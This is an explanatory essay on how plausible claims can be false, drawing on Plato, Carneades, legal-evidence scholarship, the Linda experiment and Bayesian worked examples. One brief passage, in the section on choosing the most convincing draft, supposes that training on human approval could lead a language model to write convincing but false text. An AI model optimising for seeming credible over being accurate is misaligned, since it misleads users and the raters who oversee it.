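# Plausibility and Truth: How Credible Claims Come to Be False, and What This Means for Judging Language Models

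## What do "plausible", "credible", "true" and "truthful" mean?

A claim is plausible when it seems true to someone, given what that person already believes. It is true when things are as it describes them. Plausible claims are usually true, and people rely on this when they accept a colleague's excuse or a stranger's directions without checking. But a listener can find a false story plausible because it fits everything they believe, or dismiss an accurate one as absurd. Philosophers, lawyers and psychologists have long studied how this happens. It now also matters to anyone who uses a language model, a computer system that writes fluent text on almost any subject but can be wrong.

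An early example of the difference between plausible and true comes from Plato's *Phaedrus* (translated by Harold North Fowler, 1914). Socrates repeats the advice that teachers of rhetoric gave to people with a case in court. They said that nobody there cares about the truth, only about what convinces, so a speaker should sometimes leave out what actually happened if it was unlikely. Socrates then describes a case from Tisias, one of these teachers. A small, brave man attacks a strong coward and steals his cloak, and the two end up in court. By Tisias' rules, neither should tell the truth. The coward should say that the brave man had help. The brave man should prove that they were alone, and then ask how a little man like him could have attacked such a big one.

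Both men know what happened, but neither can use the truth in court. The true story would be hard to believe without one fact, the big man's cowardice, which he is too ashamed to admit. The small man's defence is the better of the two because nearly everything in it is true. He is small, the other man is strong, and nobody else was there. Only the conclusion he wants the court to draw is false. The big man's accusation is true, but he supports it by inventing an accomplice. Plato has Socrates point out that each new lie gives the opponent something to refute.

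Tisias defined the probable as what most people think. (Fowler translates the word as "probability", but it isn't meant numerically.) Socrates answers that people accept the probable because it resembles the truth, and that whoever knows the truth is best able to find the resemblances. ICAR's *Probable, Plausible, True*, an entry in a dictionary of argumentation, gives the everyday example that nobody can sensibly say Peter looks like Paul without knowing Paul. This is a good argument against a speaker who relies on resemblance and ignores the truth, but a weaker one against the jurors. They did not see this robbery, but they know of other fights, in which the bigger man usually won. They compare the story with that experience, and they go wrong here because the case is unusual.

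### What each word applies to

"Plausible", "credible", "true" and "truthful" apply to different things, although they are easy to swap in conversation and dictionaries list several of them as synonyms. We need all four words to describe the robbery.

Truth is a relation between a claim and the world. The usual account of this relation is the correspondence theory, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Truth* (2006) summarises as the idea that what someone believes or says is true if it corresponds to the way things actually are. "The small man acted alone" is true if the small man acted alone, regardless of the verdict or how confident anyone is.

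Philosophers have proposed rivals to this theory. On the coherence theory, a belief is true if and only if it belongs to a coherent system of beliefs. The American pragmatist Charles Peirce held that true beliefs are the ones that would remain settled after prolonged investigation. A plausible claim can still be false on Peirce's view, because investigators may later reject what seems obvious now. The same holds for the coherence theory, at least in the form that Harold Joachim defended in 1906. Although the theory makes both plausibility and truth a matter of how beliefs fit together, Joachim had in mind a single complete whole, of which any actual judgment captures only a part. A juror's opinions on one afternoon fall far short of that whole. So a reader can stay neutral about the nature of truth and still accept that a plausible claim may be false.

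Plausibility is a relation between a claim and whoever is considering it. Connell and Keane (2006), in *A model of plausibility*, describe a highly plausible scenario as one that fits prior knowledge well. They built a computer model of human plausibility judgments on that basis and found the same assumption throughout earlier research on the subject. Klein and colleagues (2023), in *The plausibility transition model for sensemaking*, describe judging plausibility as gauging whether it makes sense that something could have happened as it did. Vorms, Harris and colleagues (2022), in *Plausibility matters*, observe that people can give some degree of plausibility to most of the claims they meet in real life, including ones they have never heard before.

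Because prior knowledge differs from person to person, so does plausibility. Lombardi, Nussbaum and Sinatra (2016), in *Plausibility judgments in conceptual change and epistemic cognition*, are interested in exactly the topics on which scientists and laypeople find different things plausible. A juror who had known the big man for years might believe the true story of the robbery at once. Strictly speaking, then, "plausible" is incomplete until someone adds "to whom", and a writer who leaves that out generally means "to people like me". (Scholars have also used the word in other senses, some with formulas attached.)

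A source or message is credible when it appears to deserve belief. People rely most on a source's credibility when they cannot judge the content themselves, as when a patient accepts a diagnosis because a doctor made it. The phrase "apparent credibility" is a useful reminder that the appearance can mislead. Lawyers often use "credibility" more narrowly. In many courts it means a witness's sincerity, and judges use "reliability" for the accuracy of her evidence.

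A persuasive message changes what its audience believes, whereas a plausible one may change nothing, because the audience already believed it or was not listening. People also accept claims for reasons that have little to do with plausibility. ICAR gives the example of the Night of the Long Knives in 1934, when Hitler had Ernst Röhm and other leaders of the SA, the Nazi party's paramilitary force, murdered, and justified the killings by saying that Röhm had been plotting against him. The story was plausible because men close to power have often plotted against their leaders, but historians have since shown that Röhm had no such plot. The story's success can't be credited to its plausibility alone, because Nazi propaganda and violence were also influencing the public in those weeks.

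Honesty and truthfulness are properties of speakers. An honest speaker asserts what she believes. A truthful speaker reliably avoids asserting falsehoods, which is harder because it requires accurate beliefs as well as good intentions.

Courts have had to distinguish honesty from accuracy, because a mistaken eyewitness can send an innocent person to prison without lying. In *Identification evidence*, the Judicial Commission of NSW suggests that judges warn jurors that an honest witness may not be reliable, and that a witness who sincerely believes she has identified the right person will usually be "quite impressive, even persuasive". Her error is hard to catch because she isn't lying and so shows none of the signs of it. Two or more honest witnesses can be just as mistaken as one. When a witness is a stranger or casual acquaintance of the defendant, Queensland Courts, in *Identification*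 (2017), likewise advise jurors to satisfy themselves that the witness is accurate as well as honest.

A dishonest statement can also be true, though this is rarer. Suppose a man wants a rival to miss a train. He believes it leaves at nine, so he says it leaves at ten. But the timetable changed last week, and the train does leave at ten. The man was dishonest, yet he told his rival the truth. Nobody would call him truthful for this, because truthfulness requires reliability and he told the truth by accident.

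Truthfulness in this sense can describe a machine as well as a person, because anyone can check whether its assertions are accurate without deciding whether it has beliefs. Honesty is harder to apply to a machine, and philosophers disagree about whether language models have any concern with truth.

A language model learns patterns from a large body of text and uses them to produce new text. In the first stage, pretraining, the model estimates which fragment of text comes next in a passage, and the training process adjusts it to give the actual next fragment a higher probability. Post-training then shapes how the model answers, so that, for example, it replies to a question instead of adding more questions. Training on human approval is a kind of post-training that rewards answers people rate highly. Its best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people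 typically compare answers, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and the language model learns to write answers that the second model scores highly. Developers also reward answers that pass a program's checks, such as computer code that passes its tests.

### Carneades on the persuasive impression

Carneades (214 to about 129 BCE) separated truth from plausibility more carefully than anyone before him whose views survive. He headed the Academy, the school Plato founded, when its members were known for arguing against claims to certain knowledge. Their main opponents, the Stoics, held that some impressions have a clarity that no false impression could have, and that a wise person who accepts only those will never be wrong. The Academics cited twins, eggs and dreams as cases where a false impression may be impossible to tell from a true one. The Stoics made the good reply that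 a person with no impressions to rely on would have no basis for acting. Carneades answered with his theory of the persuasive impression.

Carneades left no philosophical writings, and the fullest report of his view comes from Sextus Empiricus's *Against the Logicians*, written some three or four centuries later. An impression is the way something strikes someone, such as the look of a snake in the corner of a dark room. It has one relation to its object and another to the person who has it. It is true if it agrees with the object and false if it doesn't, and it is either apparently true or not apparently true to the person. The Academics called an apparently true impression persuasive. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ancient Greek Skepticism* labels the two relations truth and plausibility. In the vocabulary used above, "plausible" fits what Carneades meant better than "persuasive",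 because he was describing how things seem to a person and not a change in that person's beliefs.

In explaining why some impressions seem true, Carneades set aside faint ones, where the object is too small or too far away, or the observer's eyesight is poor. Reinhardt (2018), in *Pithana and probabilia*, argues that for Carneades an impression is persuasive at first because its content is consistent with views the person already holds, and that clarity only makes this possible. If Reinhardt is right, Carneades' notion was very close to the one that Connell and Keane programmed into a computer some 2,100 years later.

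Carneades granted that persuasive impressions are sometimes false, but he thought this happened rarely. He thought it would be foolish to distrust impressions that are usually right, since people run their lives on what is usually true. Trusting such impressions seems reasonable when looking at ordinary objects in good light. It is much less safe in Plato's courtroom, where both speakers have chosen their words to seem truthful.

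He advised testing a persuasive impression further when more depends on it. Sextus describes two levels of checking beyond the impression itself.

The next level up is to check whether anything conflicts with the impression. Impressions come in clusters. Someone who sees Socrates also sees his height, colouring and ragged cloak, and trusts the sight more when all of these agree. A doctor likewise diagnoses a fever from a high temperature together with a fast pulse, flushing and thirst. But this check can mislead, as an example from Sextus shows. Menelaus had brought a phantom from Troy, believing it was his wife Helen, and left it on his ship. He then saw the real Helen on the island of Pharos, but refused to trust this true impression because it conflicted with his false belief that she was on board.

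The most demanding level is to check every item in the cluster and the conditions of the observation, such as whether the observer's eyes are good, the air is clear, the object is large enough, the distance is moderate, and there was enough time. Sextus compares this to the way an assembly vets candidates for public office. Queensland Courts today have judges put nearly the same questions to jurors about an eyewitness: how long she watched the person, at what distance, in what light, and whether anything blocked her view.

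How much to check depends on the stakes and the time available. Carneades' followers said that people question one witness in a small matter and several in a larger one. In a still more serious matter, they compare each witness's account with what the others have said. Someone running from enemies who thinks he sees an ambush in a ditch should turn away at once, because he has no time to check and loses little if he is wrong. The man in the dark room has more time. He sees a coil on the floor, takes it for a snake and jumps over it. He then looks back and sees that it hasn't moved. Snakes also lie still when they are stiff with cold, so he pokes it with a stick before accepting that it isn't a snake.

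The man in the example notices that his first check was weak, because a cold snake can lie as still as a rope. Prodding the object with a stick is a better test, since a snake would probably move, but he could still be wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Carneades* (2004) counts the theory as an early form of fallibilism, the view that people can have good grounds for a belief without ever ruling out all chance of error.

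Scholars have long disagreed about whether Carneades believed this theory himself. His student Clitomachus, who reportedly recorded his teaching in 400 books, admitted that he could never work out what Carneades thought. Some scholars think Carneades built the theory only to rebut the Stoics' claim that nobody could live without certainty. He also argued that there is no criterion of truth, which supports their reading because it would seem to rule out his own criterion. Cicero thought he held the theory in earnest. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes one way he could have done so consistently. Carneades distinguished assenting to a claim, which means taking it to be true, from approving it, which means finding it convincing without any commitment to its truth. He could then approve of his own theory without assenting to it.

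Interpreters also disagree about what following a persuasive impression involves, and this disagreement bears more directly on the link between plausibility and truth. Obdrzalek (2006), in *Living in Doubt*, distinguishes two interpretations. On the weak one, which Michael Frede and others have defended, a person goes along with whatever convinces him and takes no view on whether it is likely to be true. On the strong one, he takes it to be probably true. Obdrzalek favours the strong interpretation, largely because of the tests. If persuasion had no connection with truth, there would be no more reason to check the quality of the air than to dance a jig. The checks make sense only to someone who thinks they raise the chance of being right. Obdrzalek concedes that the strong interpretation risks committing Carneades to the claim that people sometimes have infallible access to the truth, which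 is an odd view for a sceptic. Still, the argument seems hard to answer as an explanation of why anyone would bother with the checks. The distinction between an impression's two relations holds on either interpretation.

### Four combinations

A claim can be plausible or not and true or not, so there are four possibilities. The judge in the table below is an adult with an ordinary education who has not looked up any of the claims.

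| | True | False |
|---|---|---|
| **Plausible** | Bread left uncovered overnight goes hard. | Bread stays soft longer in the fridge than in a bread bin. |
| **Not plausible** | In a class of 23 pupils, two are more likely than not to share a birthday. | A week-old loaf weighs twice as much as it did when it was fresh. |

The fridge claim fits what everybody knows about cold and food. Cold slows mould, but it also makes the starch in bread firm up faster, so the loaf goes stale sooner. The birthday claim sounds wrong because most people compare 23 with 365. But any pair of pupils could match, and 23 pupils form 23 × 22 ÷ 2 = 253 pairs. If birthdays fall evenly across the year, the chance of at least one match is just over 50%.

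A reader who follows those explanations will probably now find the birthday claim plausible and the fridge claim doubtful. Both claims have changed rows in the table but not columns, because whether they are true doesn't depend on what the reader knows. Plausibility also comes in degrees, so dividing it into rows requires a cutoff.

People may never hear the true claims in the bottom row. Klein and colleagues cite the observation that someone who encounters a sufficiently implausible event may hesitate to report it for fear that nobody will believe them. The big man in Plato's story is in that position. If he told the court that a small man robbed him single-handed, his claim would be true, but the court might not believe it.

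## How does a plausible claim differ from a probable one?

A judge who calls a defendant's story plausible may mean that it could have happened, that it probably did, or only that it would account for the evidence. A story can fit one of these descriptions without fitting the others. In *What Does It Mean to Be «Plausible»?*, Dahlman (2024) found twelve meanings of the word in statements about legal evidence. Dahlman, a Swedish lawyer, admits to using "plausible" while hoping that nobody would ask what he meant. He could not say whether he meant a probability of 10 to 25%, around 50%, or 75 to 90%.

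Dahlman defines the meanings in terms of probability. Call the hypothesis H, for example "the husband killed her", and the evidence E. P(H|E) is the posterior probability, which is how probable the hypothesis is in light of the evidence. P(E|H) turns this round, and is how probable the evidence would be if the hypothesis were true. The sign >> means "much greater than" and ≈ means "about equal to". Six of the twelve meanings are basic:

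- *Possible*: P(H|E) > 0. The hypothesis has at least some chance of being true.
- *Degree of probability*: P(H|E), whatever its value. "Very plausible" just means "very probable".
- *Eligible*: 0.5 > P(H|E) >> 0. The hypothesis is less likely than not, but its chance is well above zero.
- *Probable*: 1 >> P(H|E) > 0.5. The hypothesis is more likely than not, but far from certain.
- *Front-runner*: P(Hm|E) > P(Ha|E) for every alternative Ha. The main hypothesis, Hm, is more probable than any rival under consideration.
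- *Predictive*: P(E|H) ≈ 1. The evidence is what we would expect to see if the hypothesis were true.

Suppose the police have four suspects and give them probabilities of 30%, 25%, 25% and 20%. The theory that the 30% suspect did it is eligible and is the most likely of the four, but it is probably false. If new evidence raised its probability to 70%, it would become probable and, by the formula, stop being eligible, but few people would say it had stopped being plausible. The upper limit seems to reflect what listeners usually infer from the word "plausible", which is that the speaker doesn't think the theory is more likely than not, since a speaker who did could have said so.

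The other six meanings add something to "eligible", "probable" or "front-runner". Three describe a judgment at first sight, based on general background knowledge (Epf) rather than the details of the case. "Probable at first sight", for example, means 1 >> P(H|Epf) > 0.5. When the police know only that someone has murdered a woman in her home, they may find it plausible that her husband did it, because husbands commit many such murders. These three meanings come closest to the psychologists' idea of plausibility as fit with prior knowledge.

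The last three meanings signal that a judgment is not robust, because further evidence could easily change it. Let E0 be the evidence so far and Ei whatever a further investigation would add. "Probable but not robust" then combines two conditions:

1 >> P(H|E0) > 0.5 and P[P(H|E0, Ei) < 0.5] >> 0

The hypothesis is more likely than not now, but there is a considerable chance that more evidence would lower its probability below one half. A detective who has one good witness but no phone records yet might be in this position.

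### Fitting the evidence is not enough

Of the six basic meanings, only "predictive" concerns P(E|H), the probability of the evidence given the hypothesis. Statisticians call this the likelihood, though in everyday English "likelihood" is a synonym for probability. According to Dahlman, lawyers often have the predictive meaning in mind when they call a hypothesis a plausible explanation of the evidence.

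His example is a murdered woman with her husband's DNA on her clothes. If the husband killed her, we would expect to find his DNA there, so P(E|H) ≈ 1. But we would also expect to find it if someone else killed her, because husbands ordinarily leave DNA on their wives' clothes. Both hypotheses predict the evidence, so both are plausible explanations of it. Evidence supports a hypothesis only when that hypothesis predicts it better than the alternative does, so the DNA does not change the probability that the husband is guilty.

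Evidence can clearly favour a hypothesis and still leave it improbable. Suppose a disease affects 1 person in 1,000. Of the people who have it, 95% develop a certain set of symptoms, and 5% of people without it have the same symptoms from other causes. A patient with these symptoms may go home convinced of having the disease, because it would explain them very well.

Among 100,000 people, about 100 have the disease, and 95 of those have the symptoms. Of the 99,900 people without the disease, 5%, or 4,995, also have the symptoms. That makes 5,090 people with the symptoms, so the probability that the patient has the disease is 95 ÷ 5,090, or about 2%.

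Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for working out a posterior probability, gives the same answer:

P(H|E) = P(E|H)P(H) ÷ [P(E|H)P(H) + P(E|not H)P(not H)]

= (0.95 × 0.001) ÷ (0.95 × 0.001 + 0.05 × 0.999) ≈ 0.019

P(H) is the base rate, here 1 in 1,000. The symptoms raised the probability from 0.1% to almost 2%, but the disease is so rare that false alarms still greatly outnumber real cases. If the patient had just come back from a place where 1 person in 10 has the disease, the same calculation would give 68%, even though the disease would explain the symptoms no better than before.

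The diagnosis is therefore plausible in the predictive sense but not in the sense of "probable". It is eligible if 2% counts as well above zero, and a doctor might reasonably say that it does if the disease is deadly and the test is cheap. The disease could even be the front-runner. If sixty other causes shared the remaining 98% equally, each would have a probability of about 1.6%, making the rare disease the best single guess.

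### Linda and the extra detail

Adding detail to a story can also make it more plausible, but not more probable. Under the conjunction rule, the probability that two claims are both true is never higher than the probability of either one (P(A and B) ≤ P(A)), because A is true whenever A and B are both true. In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, Tversky and Kahneman (1983) called this perhaps the simplest law of probability and showed that people readily break it.

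Their best-known experiment is about Linda, a fictional woman who is 31, single, outspoken and very bright. She studied philosophy, cared deeply about discrimination and social justice as a student, and took part in anti-nuclear demonstrations. In one version, participants ranked eight statements about her from most to least probable. Rapaport (2007) reprints the list in *Introduction to Cognitive Science*. It includes statements that Linda teaches in an elementary school, that she sells insurance, and that she works in a bookstore and takes yoga classes. The key statements were "Linda is a bank teller" and "Linda is a bank teller and is active in the feminist movement".

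Tversky and Kahneman also ran a version they called the transparent test, with only those two statements, so that anyone who knew the rule could see that it applied. Even so, 85% of participants chose the feminist bank teller as more probable. In another version, people rated each statement from 1 to 9. *Irrationality in humans and creativity in AI* reports that 82% rated the feminist bank teller higher, and that the average ratings were 5.6 for her and 3.5 for the plain bank teller.

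Tversky and Kahneman's explanation was that people judge how well each statement matches the description, or its "representativeness". The data fit this closely. *Why the Conjunction Effect Is Rarely a Fallacy* cites a correlation of 0.98 between the statements' average rankings by probability and by representativeness.

A claim can match a description better and still be less probable. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 women who work as bank tellers are active feminists, and that Linda's description fits 10 of those 100 and 9 of the other 900. The description then fits 10% of the feminist bank tellers but only 1.9% of all the bank tellers, a difference of about five times. But only 10 of the 19 bank tellers who fit the description are feminists, so "bank teller" is still the more probable answer. A participant who chose "feminist bank teller" would have correctly judged which answer has the higher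 P(E|H), the probability of the description given the answer, but not which has the higher P(H|E), the probability of the answer given the description.

*The reasonable doubt standard as inference to the best explanation* (Jellema, 2020) discusses the killing of a woman in a Dutch forest near Simonshaven in 2009. Her husband said that a stranger had jumped out of the bushes, knocked him out and attacked her. The police found shell casings but no gun, and the prosecution suggested that the husband could have dumped it in a nearby river. This made the case against him more complete, but "he killed her and threw the gun in the river" can't be more probable than "he killed her", which is also true if he buried the gun. Finding the gun in the river would have made his guilt more probable, because the court would then have had new evidence.

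### Did people misread the question?

The main objection to the Linda experiment is that participants may have been answering a different question from the one the experimenters intended. Hertwig and Gigerenzer (1999), in *The 'Conjunction Fallacy' Revisited*, point out that "probable" has many everyday meanings, including "plausible" and "credible". They also draw on the philosopher Paul Grice's principle that listeners tend to assume whatever a speaker tells them is relevant. If the experimenter wants a mathematical answer, Linda's description is irrelevant, because the conjunction rule gives the answer without it. So participants look for a meaning of "probable" that makes the description relevant.

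To test this, they gave the Linda problem to 18 students in Munich, and 15 broke the rule. They then asked the students to explain "probability" to an imaginary person who didn't know the word. Only 7 of the 39 explanations were mathematical, and 12 of the 15 students who broke the rule gave no mathematical explanation. When the students picked meanings from a list, the most common choices were "possibility" (11), "conceivability" (9) and "plausibility" (8). The experiment was in German, whose word for "probable", *wahrscheinlich*, goes back to a Latin word meaning "like the truth". Socrates describes the probable in much the same way in the *Phaedrus*.

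The sample was small, and the students explained the word only after using it, so they may have been describing what they had just done. A second experiment with 90 students in Salzburg is more convincing. Some of them first rated how typical Linda was of each category, which gave the description a use before they were asked about probability. The share who broke the rule fell from 88% to 59%. Among students who thought aloud, it fell from 82% to 27%, and Hertwig and Gigerenzer could not explain why the drop was so much larger. In a third experiment, 20 students estimated how many of 200 women like Linda were bank tellers and how many were feminist bank tellers, and none broke the rule. Asking for estimates instead of rankings also reduces the error, so it probably accounts for some of this improvement.

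Tversky and Kahneman anticipated that people who saw "bank teller" next to "feminist bank teller" might take the first to mean a bank teller who isn't a feminist. So they gave the two statements to separate groups, each alongside other statements about Linda. Collins reports in *Debating the conjunction fallacy* that, with 86 participants in all, the feminist bank teller got an average rank of 3.3 and the bank teller 4.4, where 1 is the most probable. Nobody saw both statements, so the contrast between them can't explain the result.

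Another of their experiments avoided the word "probability". Participants imagined 20 rolls of a die with four green faces and two red ones, and bet on a sequence that would win them $25 if it came up. One option was red, green, red, red, red. Another was the same sequence with a green in front. The longer sequence can't appear unless the shorter one does, but 65% of participants bet on it, presumably because the extra green made it look more typical of a mostly green die. A misunderstanding of the word "probable" is unlikely to explain this.

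Kahneman and Tversky replied to Gigerenzer in *On the Reality of Cognitive Illusions* (1996) that people also make large, systematic errors when they estimate frequencies. In *The conjunction fallacy and the many meanings of and* (2008), Hertwig, Benz and Krauss examined the other ambiguous word in the problem, "and", which can also mean "and then" or "and as a result". Tentori and Crupi used the same procedure to control for how people read "and" in *On the conjunction fallacy and the meaning of and, yet again* (2011), but their results contradicted those of the 2008 paper. Charness, Karni and Levin found that fewer people broke the conjunction rule when they had a small financial incentive, and far fewer when they could discuss the problem in groups of two or three.

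The objection probably explains much of the 85%, but not all of it. On either account, many people who were asked to judge probability judged something closer to plausibility. The two sides disagree mainly about whether this was a mistake.

### Is plausibility a kind of probability?

Dahlman thinks that every use of "plausible" he found can be expressed in terms of probability, and that lawyers would do better to say which meaning they intend. The American evidence scholars Ronald Allen and Michael Pardo deny that plausibility is the same as probability or reduces to it. On their relative plausibility theory, each side in a trial offers an explanation of the evidence, and the judge or jury compares how plausible the explanations are. When critics asked for a definition of plausibility, Allen answered that it "can exist happily as an undefined primitive", a basic term that a theory uses without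 defining.

A theory can leave some terms undefined. Geometry can leave "point" undefined, but its axioms fix what anyone may infer about points. Instead of axioms, Allen and Pardo give a looser list of qualities that make one explanation better than another: simplicity, consistency, the number and variety of facts it explains, and fit with background beliefs. Dahlman objects that the list covers what makes a hypothesis plausible but not what "plausible" means. He also argues that nobody can properly test a theory whose main term has so many meanings, because whatever courts do will agree with the theory in some sense of the term.

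Their disagreement is narrower than it looks. As Jellema points out, Pardo and Allen themselves hold that the better an explanation is, the more likely it is to be true. They object to probability largely on practical grounds, because judges and jurors usually can't put meaningful numbers on competing stories. *A Plea for Plausibility* argues similarly that people making decisions of any kind can seldom meet the numerical demands of probability theory. But people can judge a probability without giving it a number, just as a parent can judge a child's temperature by feeling their forehead. Gelbach (2019), in *It's all relative*, accepts relative plausibility as a good description of how courts find facts and sees no conflict between it and probability. Dahlman's formulas aren't fully precise either, because they specify which probability a speaker is talking about, but >> and ≈ leave open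 how large it has to be.

The philosopher Nicholas Rescher went further than Allen and Pardo and gave plausibility its own rules. Walton (1992) explains the central one in *Rules for Plausible Reasoning*. If a set of consistent premises logically implies a conclusion, the conclusion is at least as plausible as the least plausible premise. That premise is also where a sensible opponent will attack the argument.

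This rule fixes how plausible two claims are together. "A and B" implies A, so A must be at least as plausible as "A and B", and the same goes for B. In the other direction, A and B as separate premises imply "A and B", so the combination must be at least as plausible as the weaker of the two. It follows that

plausibility(A and B) = the lower of plausibility(A) and plausibility(B)

If a story has ten independent parts, each with a probability of 0.9, the probability that all ten are true is 0.9^10, or about 0.35. But if each part has a plausibility of 0.9, Rescher's rule gives the whole story a plausibility of 0.9 too. In probability theory, a combination of two claims is never more probable than the weaker one, and is equally probable only if the weaker one can't be true without the other. Rescher's rule therefore always assigns the highest value that probability theory would allow.

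Walton gives two examples against the rule. The claim that a coin will land heads on both of two flips is less plausible than the claim that it will land heads on either flip considered by itself. There might also be good evidence that Jones is less than five feet tall, and other good evidence that Jones is an All-Star forward for the Los Angeles Lakers, but it isn't plausible that both are true. Rescher required the claims to be compatible with each other and with certain basic facts, which might exclude the Jones example, but Walton replies that Rescher never said which facts.

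Rescher defined a kind of plausibility that doesn't follow the rules of probability, but it is less clear that people use the word this way. By his rule, "Linda is a feminist bank teller" can never be more plausible than "Linda is a bank teller", so the participants in the Linda experiment broke his rule as well as the conjunction rule. Rescher also observed that two competing hypotheses can both be plausible but can't both be probable. Dahlman can explain this without special rules, because two rivals can both predict the evidence, as with the husband's DNA, but can't both have a probability above one half.

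Anne Ruth Mackor, a Dutch scholar who works on legal evidence, thinks "plausible" essentially describes a judgment that is not robust. A detective who calls a theory plausible means that it leads for now but that more evidence could easily change this. Mackor's account captures something a single number leaves out, because a 60% estimate after a day's work and one after a year's work call for different decisions. She takes this to show that plausibility differs from probability. Dahlman agrees that P(H|E), the probability of a hypothesis given the evidence, doesn't capture plausibility alone, but he can express the rest as the probability that further evidence would change the estimate, which seems to fit Mackor's explanation well.

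### A murder on an island

In the Simonshaven case, the defence argued that the husband had arthritis in his hands and couldn't have struck such violent blows, though a witness later said he had seen the husband hauling heavy car parts. Jellema imagines that the arthritis was real and that the murder took place on a small, deserted island. The theory that the husband did it would still explain the killing badly, given the state of his hands, but it would become highly probable if a thorough investigation showed that nobody else could have been on the island. The rare disease was the reverse case, a diagnosis that explained the symptoms well but was improbable because they had so many other possible causes.

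Jellema returned to the island in a doctoral thesis, *(Im)probable stories* (2023), and used it to argue against the relative plausibility theory. If a court can convict only when the explanation of guilt is plausible, Jellema argued, it would have to acquit a man who is almost certainly guilty. Dahlman agrees that this would be absurd, but doubts that Allen's theory has this result. He thinks Jellema is describing how plausible the man's guilt seemed at first sight. He assumes Allen would convict because no plausible story of the man's innocence remains. Jellema and Allen would then agree about the verdict and differ only in how they use the word "plausible".

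Dahlman is probably right that they are talking past each other, but his account of Jellema's meaning doesn't quite fit Jellema's earlier article. In that article, an explanation is plausible to the extent that it accounts for the evidence, fits with background beliefs and is coherent. Ruling out other suspects changes none of these things, so the case against the husband stays implausible however long the investigation lasts. The arthritis doesn't fit Dahlman's account either, because it is a fact about this particular man, and Dahlman defines a judgment at first sight as one that rests on general knowledge.

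The same confusion could decide a real case. Suppose two jurors must convict if the defendant's innocent explanation is implausible, and both think it has a 20% chance of being true. One takes "plausible" to mean "eligible" and votes to acquit, because 20% is well above zero. The other takes it to mean "front-runner" and votes to convict, because guilt is far ahead at 80%. They agree about the evidence and the wording of the rule, so they may never find out why they disagree about the verdict.

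## When is plausibility evidence of truth?

Plausibility is evidence that a claim is true only to the extent that true claims look plausible more often than false ones do. If false claims look plausible just as often, a claim's plausibility is no reason to believe it.

Bayes' theorem gives the exact rule, which is easiest to use with odds. The odds of a claim are the chance that it is true divided by the chance that it is false, so a 70% chance means odds of 7 to 3. The prior odds are the odds before anyone considers how the claim looks, and the posterior odds are the odds afterwards:

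posterior odds = prior odds × P(looks plausible | true) ÷ P(looks plausible | false)

The last two terms are likelihoods, and the evidence here is the claim's plausible look.

Suppose someone reads 1,000 claims, of which 700 are true. Of the true claims, 95%, or 665, look plausible to her. So do 30% of the false ones, or 90. She finds 755 claims plausible altogether, and 665 of them are true, which is 88%. The formula gives the same answer: 7/3 × 0.95/0.30 is about 7.4, and odds of 7.4 to 1 are a chance of 88%. (All these figures are illustrative, and so are those in the other worked examples.)

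Now suppose that 90% of the false claims look plausible. She then finds 935 claims plausible, of which 665, or 71%, are true. This is barely above the base rate of 70%, so she would have done almost as well by believing everything she read.

In this second case, only 35 true claims and 30 false ones look implausible to her, so a claim that looks implausible has a 54% chance of being true, well below 70%. Implausibility is therefore a fairly good reason for her to check a claim, even though plausibility is almost no reason to accept one.

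The figures of 30% and 90% could describe two readers of the same claims, such as a heart specialist and a patient reading about heart drugs. They could also describe two sources, such as a timetable, where a misprint can be as obvious as a train leaving at 27:40, and a con artist, who designs stories to be believed. These rates are hard to learn from experience. A reader who checks only the claims that look wrong to her will never discover the false ones that looked right, so she may overestimate her judgment.

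### Choosing the most convincing draft

Even when looking plausible is good evidence of truth, a more convincing text can be less likely to be true. Suppose that 70% of a set of drafts are true, and that 5% of the true drafts and 10% of the false ones are "very convincing". Out of 1,000 drafts, 35 true ones and 30 false ones are very convincing. Someone who chooses a very convincing draft will therefore get a true one only 54% of the time, compared with 70% for someone who picks from all the drafts at random.

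False drafts might be very convincing more often than true ones because their authors have more freedom. Someone making things up can invent whatever detail the reader would like to see, and can leave out the awkward exceptions and admissions of ignorance that a true account may have to include. But this pattern is an assumption of the example and doesn't always hold. Among careful writers who check their facts, the most convincing drafts may well be the most accurate.

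Both patterns can hold for the same drafts. Suppose, as in the first case above, that 665 of the true drafts and 90 of the false ones look at least plausible. An editor who takes the first draft that looks at least plausible will be right 88% of the time. If she sets aside the very convincing drafts, 630 true ones and 60 false ones remain, and 91% of these are true.

A more demanding editor reads 20 drafts and picks the most convincing. If the drafts are independent of one another, there is a 74% chance that at least one is very convincing, in which case her choice is true 54% of the time. Otherwise she picks a merely plausible draft, which is true 91% of the time. Overall, her choice is true about 64% of the time, so she does worse than the first editor despite reading more. With 100 drafts, her accuracy would fall to almost exactly 54%.

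The harm in this example comes from choosing drafts for a quality that false drafts have more often than true ones. It can happen even though neither editor wants a false draft and even if no author is lying. Training on human approval could have the same effect on a language model, and researchers have run experiments to test whether it does.

### Reports that agree

Carneades advised testing a plausible claim by checking whether other reports agree with it. Suppose a claim starts with a 10% chance of being true, and two witnesses then report it. Each report is eight times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. If the witnesses are independent, the posterior odds are 1/9 × 8 × 8, or 64 to 9, which is a chance of 88%. If the second witness copied the first, her report adds nothing, and the odds are 8 to 9. That is a chance of 47%, so the claim is still slightly more likely to be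 false than true.

Some cases fall between independence and copying. Suppose each witness, working alone, would report the claim 80% of the time if it were true and 10% of the time if it were false. If there is a 50% chance that the second witness copied the first, the two reports raise the claim's probability to only 59%. Olsson (2002) points out in *What Is the Problem of Coherence and Truth?* that a slight influence of one report on another doesn't eliminate the value of their agreement. That is right, but in this example even a 10% chance of copying lowers the probability to 79%, from 88% without copying.

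"Independent" has a special meaning here. Poston (2021), in *Coherence & Confirmation*, gives the example of a leak in the bathroom. If his son reports the leak, Poston will expect his daughter to report it too, because there probably is one. The children's reports are therefore related, but they are still conditionally independent. Once we know whether there is a leak, hearing from one child tells us nothing more about what the other will say. In symbols, if A is the claim and E1 and E2 are the two reports,

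P(E2 | E1, A) = P(E2 | A) and P(E2 | E1, not A) = P(E2 | not A)

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification* quotes a 1946 passage in which the philosopher C. I. Lewis explains why agreement between independent witnesses can be such strong evidence. A false witness has a very large number of stories to choose from, so for two of them to pick the same one by chance would be like drawing the only white marble from a huge lot twice in a row.

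Lewis's comparison works best when no false story is more tempting than the others. Plausible falsehoods are the ones people are most likely to agree on without consulting each other. For example, twenty people who have never met might all say that bread stays soft longer in the fridge, because they share the same mistaken idea of what cold does to food. Their agreement is poor evidence even though no one copied anyone.

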